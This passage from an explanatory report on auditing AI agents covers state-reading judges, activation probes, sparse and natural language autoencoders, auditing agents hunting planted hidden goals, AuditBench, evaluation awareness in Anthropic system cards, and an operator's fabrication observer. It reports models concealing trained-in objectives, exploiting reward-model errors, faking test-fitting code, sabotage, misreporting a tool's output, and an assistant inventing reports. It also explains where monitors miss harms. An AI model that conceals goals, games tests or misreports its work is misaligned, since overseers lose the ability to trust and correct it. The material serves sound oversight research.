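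That may still be acceptable if missing a harm is much worse than wasting a review. But about 41 per cent of those OS-Harm runs were harmful, and where harm is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. Setia and colleagues think the problem lies in the first version of their tool, and that a state reader would raise fewer false alarms if it had to cite specific evidence for each suspicion or abstain. Sauron's low false-alarm rate suggests that this could work, though Sauron was tested on different tasks.

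The state reader also abstained on 26 of the 75 browser runs, while the trajectory judge gave a verdict on every run. All 26 were harmless, so the abstentions did not lower the state reader's recall, but someone would still have to decide what to do with them. In 19 cases the state reader ran out of steps or got stuck repeating the same read, and in four it hit an error. In only three did it conclude that it could not verify the outcome.

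On OS-Harm, the state reader took about two and a half minutes per run and cost 3.6 US cents, roughly 1.7 times as much as the combined judge, before adding the trajectory judge's single call. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) and 97 seconds per phone task, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. On recordings, it used about three to ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges together, depending on the benchmark. These amounts are small compared with the cost of a wrongly paid refund, but they add up for an operator with millions of runs.

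### Disagreement as a signal for human review

An operator can accept the verdict when the trajectory judge and the state reader agree, and send the run to a person when they differ. On OS-Harm the two agreed on 123 of 147 runs, or 84 per cent, and 15 per cent of the agreed verdicts were wrong. When every run was given a verdict, and counted as harmful if either judge reported harm, 20 per cent of the verdicts were wrong.

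| Which judge alone reported harm | File system | Browser | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reader | 11 right, 0 wrong | 16 right, 0 wrong | 6 right, 9 wrong |
| Trajectory judge | 2 right, 0 wrong | None | 8 right, 1 wrong |

In the file system and browser, all 29 disagreements were real harms that one judge had missed, if the doubtful label is correct. But the file-system set had only one harmless run, so the judges had almost no chance to raise a false alarm there. On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge was usually right when it alone reported harm, while the state reader was wrong more often than right when it alone did. A reviewer who knew this could start with the more reliable alarms, but nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for other agents.

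Two judges can agree that a run was safe when it was not. The OS-Harm judges agreed on 19 wrong verdicts, and in 14 of them both had missed a harm. Reviewing only disagreements would not catch these cases, so an operator who relies on this method still needs to check a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree.

Disagreement between audits that read different kinds of state is also useful. Sun and colleagues combined several VeriCUA audits of the same phone runs and had the system abstain if two of them reached opposite verdicts. No single audit matched the benchmark's labels on more than 79 per cent of runs. Together, three audits that used the same kinds of reads matched 81 per cent, and adding one that could examine images raised this to 87 per cent. Visual evidence also helped when the researchers kept the number of audits the same, so the gain did not come only from running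 more audits.

A benchmark's official labels are sometimes wrong. Among 814 recorded runs, Sun and colleagues found 81 where VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the official label. They gave these to a model from a different family, which saw neither the label nor the verdict. Its judgment matched VeriCUA's on 51 runs and the official label on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. On the live OSWorld tasks, they estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives were successful runs that the official check had wrongly failed.

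Setia and colleagues suggest using a state reader in the same way, to improve fixed checks instead of replacing them. An operator would run it once on a wide range of tasks and review the cases where it contradicts the existing checks. Each confirmed harm would then become a new fixed check, which takes almost no resources to rerun.

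## Reading a model's activations

A neural network's state is its activations, which are numbers that an auditor cannot simply read like a booking field or a crontab. To find out how a language model reached an answer, an auditor must interpret those numbers or ask the model. Asking is easier, but the reply is a self-report. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, and it described the school method of carrying the 1. Its activations showed a different method, in which one group of computations approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two.

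The sum was correct, and nothing suggests that Claude was hiding its method. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

Even on short prompts, the researchers' method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. Such a method is better at showing that a computation happened than at ruling one out. In another test, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no sign of the calculation. That is suspicious, but the calculation could have been in the part of the model's computation that they did not capture.

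A language model splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for every token at each of its many layers. The list, written *h* below, often has thousands of entries, none of them labeled. This semantic gap is harder to bridge than the one in raw machine memory, because no source code defines what each number means.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates from an activation whether some property is present, for example whether the statement the model has just read is true. Researchers build one in three steps:

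1. They collect texts and label each one as having the property or not.
2. They run the model on every text and save *h* at a chosen layer and token.
3. They fit a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the rest.

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The term *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If *h* had only two entries, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1.5 and *p* would be 0.82. The calculation takes so little compute that an operator could run it on every token.

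If a probe works on texts it was not fitted to, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using its representation of the state to find the capital.

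A probe can also fail on new kinds of input. If all the false statements in its training set were about geography, it may have learned something specific to geography, yet its output on a refund report would look just as precise as its output on geography. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar limit on models trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers can train these models only on questions whose answers they already know, and have to hope the skill carries over to other questions.

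### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead breaks an activation into many components, called features, without any labelled examples. In its standard form, it has two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

The first step turns *h* into a much longer list, *f*, and ReLU replaces any negative entry with zero. The second step tries to rebuild the original activation from *f*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise:

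‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ∑*f*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. After training, only a small share of the features should be active on any one token, which makes it practical to examine them individually.

A person or a language model labels an autoencoder's feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Even when the feature is known to be active, its label, such as "legal contracts", is a guess. A feature that responds to contracts might be responding to formal English, which someone could check by trying a contract in casual language and a recipe in legal language. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this kind of check with an agent that proposes competing explanations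 of a feature and tests them with prompts written for the purpose.

The result can also depend on which text the auditor measures. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares responses in which a model concealed a trained-in objective with responses in which it confessed. The features reliably separated the two groups only when measured on the response alone. Part of the difference reflected linguistic patterns that the model had before that training, so an auditor would be wrong to treat all 43 as features for concealment.

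A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may lack a separate feature for a concept that is rare in its training data, so not finding a "hidden goal" feature is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

### Activations described in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

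FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error)/(average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. The researchers got readable descriptions by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which may have introduced its own biases.

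NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. An auditor can check claims about the input by reading it, but has nothing equivalent to check claims about the model's reasoning against.

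The researchers therefore treat a description as a lead. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This prompted the team to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

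In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. Researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The trajectory alone would reveal the mismatch, but the activations helped explain it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that earlier answer, and a separate method for tracing computations supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. Their reading is reasonable, but the descriptions it relies on are themselves interpretations of the activations.

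An NLA is not fully independent of the model it describes, because both of its parts start as copies of that model. If the model holds information that it cannot put into words, the verbalizer may be unable to do so either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. But they also suggest that training for accurate reconstruction could make a verbalizer report honestly even where the original model would not.

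| Instrument | What a positive reading supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The chosen property is readable at this layer, if the input resembles the training data | Whether the model uses the information |
| Sparse autoencoder | A particular feature is active | Whether its label is right, and what has no feature |
| NLA | A theme worth investigating | Whether any specific claim is true |

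Compute also limits how much of a transcript an NLA can cover. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which rules out full coverage of many long agent runs.

### Auditing agents and a planted motive

Researchers test whether such instruments help an auditor by training models to conceal a behaviour and checking whether an auditing agent can identify it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The target had been trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this secret.

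A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They had used this model while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on unfamiliar models.

Internal tools and training-data search were both key to winning, but they overlapped. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the earlier agents succeeded when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the target and failed when the SAE's training data lacked the documents used to plant the goal. The SAE may have served partly as an indirect way to search for incriminating documents, which a real misaligned model's training data might not contain.

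Fraser-Taliente's team repeated the exercise with an NLA and an SAE trained only on generic data. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the auditor had to establish that the habits came from the model's knowledge of reward-model errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the results for auditors without access to the target's training data:

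| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With an NLA | 12–15% |
| Without an NLA, even with other internal tools | Under 3% |

The SAE's features identified individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The NLA sometimes described that motive directly, but only when it read a layer near the middle of the model. An NLA at a later layer described particular habits but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

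Even with the NLA, the auditor failed at least 85 per cent of the time. When the auditor could search the text from the first stage of the target's training but not the data from later stages, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. That first-stage text included the documents used to plant the motive. The NLA helped the auditor link a habit to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

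### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

Both of those studies used one hidden motive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents that described it and in others with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

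The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The table shows how that changed, on average, when it also had one of five tools with access to the target's internals.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
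|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% → 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 34% with or without |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Results varied widely between the tools, and two of them do more than read activations. They "steer" the model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations. One of these, meant to make the target more honest, cut the auditor's overall success to 22.3 per cent. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads. Without that tool, the average in the first row of the table would rise to about 51 per cent across the remaining four.

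The best tool for reading activations was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 14 with the activation oracle. The auditor identified it in 15 runs with each of two tools that worked only with the target's text.

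Tools of that kind also did best overall. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, then run the target on all of them and return the results to the auditor. With the most successful tool, which had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, the auditor succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. Most of the gain came on models trained with documents. On the hardest group, trained with conversations and the stronger method, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

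A tool that gives informative results by itself may still not help an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- **Agents underuse tools.** When the auditor had a basic version of the text-continuation tool, it never used it in two-thirds of runs.
- **Noise distracts them.** When the auditor could read summaries of suspicious conversations from another auditing program, it questioned the target about a third as often and missed behaviours that it usually found by chat.
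- **They fail to draw the right conclusion.** One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the tests. An SAE pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the trick.

The gap may narrow as agents improve, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even by 2025 standards. The benchmark's models may also be easier to read than models whose faults arise by accident, because training a model for one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations.

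The auditor knew that each of the 56 models had a problem to find. The success rates therefore resemble recall and don't measure how often the auditor would flag a sound model. In a smaller test in January 2026, Anthropic had a person and an auditing agent examine two sound models and three trained to sabotage work inside the company. They identified all three sabotage models and raised no false alarms. But those three had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and two sound models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

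### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Developers have begun to read the activations of models they release. One use is to check whether a model internally represents its situation as a possible test, which may not show in its text. If that representation changes the model's behaviour, the test is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

In April 2026, Anthropic included such measurements in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal readings suggested the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to conclude that it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case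 behavior".

The card also breaks the results down by turn, meaning each message from the model:

| Sign of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal reading | 9.4% |
| In the internal reading only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The internal readings picked up far more apparent awareness of being tested than the text did. But in 1.1 per cent of turns the model wrote that it might be in a test, and the readings clearly showed this awareness in only about a quarter of those turns. So the readings can miss awareness that is stated in the transcript, and a low rate in the readings does not rule out awareness.

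Because nobody can check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should raise or lower Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The readings moved in the expected direction each time, though some of the differences from rewriting could be due to chance. Anthropic reports that an NLA's readings showed signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding test and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

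In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic similarly found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Why "healthy" has no reference value

An auditor can check a booking because someone decided beforehand what the record should contain. Training produces a model's activations without anyone specifying what they should be, and a retrained version of the same model may represent the same idea with different numbers. An auditor can compare readings between conditions or models, but has no correct values to check them against.

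Converting the numbers into a rate does not solve this, because the rate depends on how the auditor counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any one of them showed awareness. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false reading, independently of the others, the rule would wrongly count about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Reading 100 tokens would raise that to about 10 per cent without any change in the model. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only for comparisons.

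An accurate reading can also have an innocent explanation. The NLA flagged two of 50 real coding conversations as test-aware, but both were about designing tests for AI models, so we would expect the model to represent the idea of a test.

Test awareness is not necessarily a fault. The document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave allows the model to suspect a test, and even to say so, but asks it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects one. An auditor checking for this can use activations to help sort runs by whether the model suspected a test, but someone still has to compare what the model did in each group.

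Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as the widely available Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with internal tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the model's test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The 29 per cent for Mythos Preview is not comparable, because it counted transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

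In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The same 43 per cent could describe a model that became slightly more careful under test or one that concealed serious misconduct, which would call for very different release decisions.

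## How auditors fail and how to test them

When an auditor breaks, its output often looks the same as when it finds nothing wrong. Wu documented this with the observer that checks the personal assistant's daily output. The observer is meant to detect fail-plausible failures such as the invented "platform crisis". The assistant's tests had caught almost none of these failures.

### Two layers and a quotation rule

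The observer's first layer is a set of five fixed rules, which Wu and Claude wrote from past incidents. The rules flag:

- error codes and other diagnostic text in material meant for the user;
- confident wording such as "research shows" attached to a blog or social media post;
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications;
- claims that ideas from two different fields are "essentially" the same, with no label for the strength of the evidence;
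- signs of padding, such as headings with no text under them.

The second layer is a language model that normally runs only when a rule fires. It judges whether the source material supports the document's claims, whether the text answers a question nobody asked, whether it treats system errors as news, and whether it looks like a report but has no content. The model must quote a passage as evidence for each accusation. Software then discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the document. If none remain, the verdict becomes "clean".

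This rule stops the model from inventing evidence and lets the operator check an accusation with a simple text search. It also rejects correct accusations whose quotations are slightly wrong, a drawback Wu accepts. It cannot ensure that the accusation follows from the quoted words.

The observer runs the model only after a rule is violated, so a day without violations requires no model calls. But a fabrication that breaks none of the rules never reaches the model, the only part of the observer that might recognise a new kind of fabrication.

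### What the observer caught

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrications based on past incidents | 6 of 6 caught |
| Sound documents | 0 of 4 flagged |
| New kinds of fabrication | 0 of 4 caught |
| Past incidents outside the observer's view | 16 of 24 |
| Live operation | No verdicts in 12 days |

The first three rows test only the fixed rules. Since the rules came from the same incidents as the first six cases, the perfect score shows that they work as written but is little evidence of how they would handle future fabrications. The new cases included an invented conference acceptance and a paraphrased system error without an error code. A false report of an acceptance can use the same words as a true one, so a rule about wording cannot distinguish them.

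Four sound documents are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample and the auditor flagged none of them, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53 per cent.

The sixteen incidents outside the observer's view left no text for it to read. They included skipped deployment steps, blocked permissions and a gateway that failed silently. Five of the other eight were only partly within its view.

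The observer raised no alarms in those twelve days, so its precision is undefined. By 5 October it had logged another 56 live entries without a verdict. It missed at least some real faults. On 18 August the operator noticed two defects in a nightly analysis that the observer's rules could not detect. The analysis contained an invented credibility label for its sources and placed a social media post in too reliable a category. There may have been little else to catch, because repairs made after the earlier incidents had probably made fabrications rarer.

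### Three of the observer's own failures

By the end of the study, Wu had recorded ten silent failures in the observer. People found them by reading its code and data or by doubting its reports. The observer's normal operation alone exposed none of them, though one of its critiques gave a clue to the first.

In one case, the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document. The sample ended in the middle of a word, and the observer wrongly reported that the document was "truncated". This error led Wu to adopt the quotation rule, but that rule alone might not have prevented it, because the characters before the cut do appear in the full document. The more direct fix was to mark where the sample leaves text out and tell the model that it is reading a sample.

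Another failure occurred the day the observer went live. Its verdicts were supposed to lower the assistant's quality scores, but the software added them to the list of problems only after it had written the scoring request, so they could not affect the scores. The daily report still listed them as integrated and affecting the scores. A code review found the fault the same day.

The third case involved a detector that raised an alarm if the same link came up twice within 14 days. The assistant keeps a list of links it has already analysed to prevent such repeats. The detector first raised a false alarm by treating a repeat from before the list existed as a fault in the list. After a repair, it correctly found a counting error in the list. Wu and Claude fixed that error, but the detector then raised another false alarm about a repeat the error had caused before the fix. The operator caught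 both false alarms by questioning the observer's daily report.

### Planted-fault tests

The 67 checks ran empty code for months because two field names did not match. The program that ran the assistant's checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but these 67 had their code in another. The program therefore ran an empty instruction, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. According to Wu, someone discovered the fault after adding a new rule, deliberately breaking what it was meant to protect, and seeing the check pass anyway.

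This was a planted-fault test, in which the tester introduces the fault that a check should catch, confirms that the check fires, and then removes the fault. Wu now requires such a test for every new check. These tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

For each of the six known fabrications, Wu and Claude also switched off the observer's rule that should catch it and confirmed that the fabrication then got through. This established that the document had been failing because of that rule and not for some other reason.

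Where the tester plants a fault, and how large it is, affects what the test can reveal. One unit test missed a broken alert because the test supplied the alert's trigger phrase itself. Making the language models unavailable in a test copy of the assistant would have exposed the problem. Another test, of a length limit, used a sample that fit within the limit, so it never checked what happened to longer text.

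In August and September 2026, Wu reviewed the assistant's other checks by asking what each would report if the thing it verified had already failed. Several would have reported success:

- a log checker returned "ok" when the whole log was missing;
- a scan for leaked passwords and keys could print "no leaks" when the scanner had not run;
- a performance check passed two metrics that nobody had ever measured;
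- a weekly test of the main language model had been testing the last backup model for three months.

A planted fault would probably have exposed all four. For example, a fake password in the scanned files would show whether the scan that reported "no leaks" could detect one. The test data needs a label and separate storage, since the observer's own tests had already contaminated its score history.

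### Audits mainly prevent old faults from returning

Planted-fault tests, like the checks they test, only cover faults that someone has already thought of. Wu calls audits "regression engines" because the assistant's audit predicted none of the 15 incidents reviewed but would now at least partly block 13 of them from recurring.

The people who wrote the new checks arrived at the 13 by judging how the checks would perform, not by counting recurrences the checks had stopped. In a more direct test, Wu and Claude broke the system in 16 ways, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The audit missed some of these at first and caught all 16 only after they added checks for the ones it had missed.

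The pattern of recurrences also supports the conclusion, though over a short period. By June, no fault had recurred after Wu turned its lesson into an automatic scan of the whole code base. All the recurrences involved lessons that Wu had applied only at the original site.

The observer has grown in the same way. On the day the operator noticed the invented credibility label, Wu added a rule for such labels. Run on the same document, the rule flagged the two known defects and nothing else. After the nightly analysis drew nearly all its citations from one month, the observer gained a check that raises an alarm if the analysis cites fewer than three different months or if one month accounts for more than 80 per cent of the dates. People still have to find new kinds of fault, so Wu still sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as a user would.

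### Shadow running and rules fixed in advance

An auditor that works on test cases may still behave badly on real data. In shadow running, the auditor processes live data and records its verdicts without changing any scores or alerting anyone.

The observer's first run on live data produced a false alarm that would have recurred every day. One of its rules treated repeated text as padding, and about ten of the assistant's sources legitimately repeat a star rating for each item. Wu and Claude fixed the rule that day, and the observer raised no alarms during the 26-day shadow period that followed.

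Before reading the shadow data, they wrote down three conditions for switching on live alerts:

- no unrepaired false alarm that would keep recurring;
- at least one confirmed correct alarm, or a period with no alarms at all;
- almost no model costs on days without a problem.

These conditions prevented the builders from inventing a reason to go live after seeing the data. But an observer that never fired would also meet all three, and this one nearly had no effect. While preparing the switch, Wu and Claude found that the observer's job never loaded the file with the live-mode setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode regardless. On the first live day, its verdicts did not reach the scores. A fourth condition, that a planted fabrication must produce an alert on the operator's phone, would have tested the whole path.

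They fixed the rules for analysing the live data on 31 July, five days after the first live run but before reading the data. Under the rules, a silent failure would count as a miss if a person found it first. The rules also required Wu to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence, and excluded the first live day because its record lacked the field that identified live mode.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

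When harmful runs are rare, most of the alarms from a properly working auditor can be false. On OS-Harm, the state reader that Setia and colleagues tested caught 64 per cent of harmful runs and flagged 14 of 86 harmless ones (a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent). Its precision was as high as 74 per cent only because 41 per cent of all the runs tested were harmful.

If π is the share of runs that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

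precision = π*r*/(π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 1 per cent of runs are harmful, the state reader's precision is:

(0.01 × 0.64)/(0.01 × 0.64 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 0.04

In 10,000 runs, 100 would be harmful and the state reader would catch about 64 of them. It would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,900 harmless runs. A reviewer would have to read about 26 alarms to find one real harm, and 36 harmful runs would still get through.

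The table applies the same formula to other ways of raising an alarm on those runs.

| Who must report harm | Precision if 41% of runs are harmful | If 10% | If 1% | If 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reader | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Trajectory judge | 87% | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| Either one | 76% | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Both | 87% | 51% | 9% | 0.9% |

Requiring both judges to report harm does not improve on the trajectory judge alone. It removes only one of the trajectory judge's six false alarms on the 86 harmless runs, and it lowers recall from 67 to 54 per cent. The two judges shared five false alarms. If their false alarms were independent, they would have shared about one.

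Even if the state reader caught every harm, its precision at a 1 per cent harm rate would rise only from 4 to 6 per cent, assuming the same false-alarm rate. For half its alarms to be correct at its present recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.65 per cent, one twenty-fifth of what it is now. Confirming such a low rate would take about 460 harmless runs without a false alarm, and OS-Harm has fewer than 100.

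These calculations assume that the auditor makes errors at the same rates in ordinary use as in the benchmark, which may be too pessimistic. In the browser tests, the state reader raised no false alarms on the 27 harmless runs for which it gave a verdict, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of 10 per cent. On half of the OS-Harm runs, a state reader built on a different model, GPT-4.1, had almost the same false-alarm rate (7 of 45).

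Computer security researchers met the same problem earlier. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion record and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson believed that if too many alarms were false, a security officer would soon learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate.

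A monitor that raises fewer false alarms may miss more harms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from the early steps of a task that it will end in unethical conduct. It calculates precision, the share of alarms that are correct, assuming that 8 per cent of cases are bad. Every alarm from GPT-5.4 was correct, but it missed 31 per cent of the bad cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14 per cent, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. No model tested achieved both a miss rate of 25 per cent or less and precision of 70 per cent or more.

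### When to interrupt a person

The number of alarms people can review should determine how sensitive the auditor is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the false-alarm rate by review capacity, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so their precision figures do not apply to it. A team that audits 10,000 runs a day and can review 50 alarms can tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent. Auditors are then best compared by how many harms each one catches at that rate.

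Some auditors' false-positive rates cannot be reduced below a certain level. If a language model scores runs for suspiciousness from 1 to 10 and gives 3 per cent of harmless runs a 10, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3 per cent.

More alarms can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and begin to approve requests automatically. In the model, the system is safest when it sends people only some of the agent's actions rather than all of them. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of real reviewers, but it agrees with Axelsson's concern.

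An auditor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when an agent is about to leak information. With a nominal flag rate of 5 per cent per call, 59 per cent of runs had at least one flag. Only 24 per cent of the flagged calls were real leaks. This many false alarms might be acceptable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but not if each flag stops the agent.

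*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit false alarms over a whole run. The method turns an auditor's scores into a running measure of how likely the run is to fail. It finds the measure's peak in each of a set of successful runs, then sets the alarm threshold above nearly all of those peaks. It needs at least 59 successful examples to keep false alarms to 5 per cent of successful runs with 95 per cent confidence. This limit holds only if new runs resemble the examples, and the method does not guarantee that the auditor will catch many failures.

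Measuring precision separately for each kind of alarm also helps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, using copies with no planted errors. For the leading models, a panel of adjudicators judged 67 per cent of mathematics flags on machine-learning papers to be false, compared with 3 per cent of flags about general issues. An operator with results like these could send the general flags to a person and check the mathematical ones by another method first.

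For most operators, interrupting someone immediately makes sense only for serious faults found by a check that rarely raises false alarms. Possible faults flagged by a language model can go into a queue for review during working hours, with the most reliable kinds of alarm first. If waiting could cause irreversible harm, the operator may have to accept more false alarms or pause the agent's action until someone has reviewed it.

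An auditor that acts on its own alarms can do more damage than one that only reports them. In September 2026, one of Wu's quality checks discarded a correct analysis because it misread a format that had changed four months earlier, and the user received only an alert. The next day, when one message channel failed, the system treated all of them as failed and sent false critical alerts and duplicate messages for eight hours.

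### Heartbeats watched from elsewhere

If an auditor reports only problems, nobody can tell from its silence whether it is still running. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes a solution used with the monitoring system Prometheus. One alert, called Watchdog, fires all the time, and an outside service notifies someone if it stops receiving that alert. This tests the whole path an alert would take, including message delivery.

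The outside service should run on a different machine from the auditor. After a monitoring script on Wu's Mac had been down for seven days, Wu made it update a heartbeat file and had a separate job check the file's age. That job can detect a crashed script, but only an outside service could detect that the Mac was off.

The watching service also needs a timeout. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) explains that if messages and tasks can take any length of time, an observer cannot tell a slow process from a dead one. The paper advises against suspecting a process after a single missed reply. Prometheus recommends allowing enough time for at least two full runs of a scheduled job. For a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, it suggests an alert after ten hours without a success.

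### How many auditors it takes to find a faulty one

A heartbeat shows that an auditor is running, but not that its verdicts are right. A second auditor could test the first, but someone would then have to test the second. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966; journal version 1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien worked out what a group of machines can establish by testing one another.

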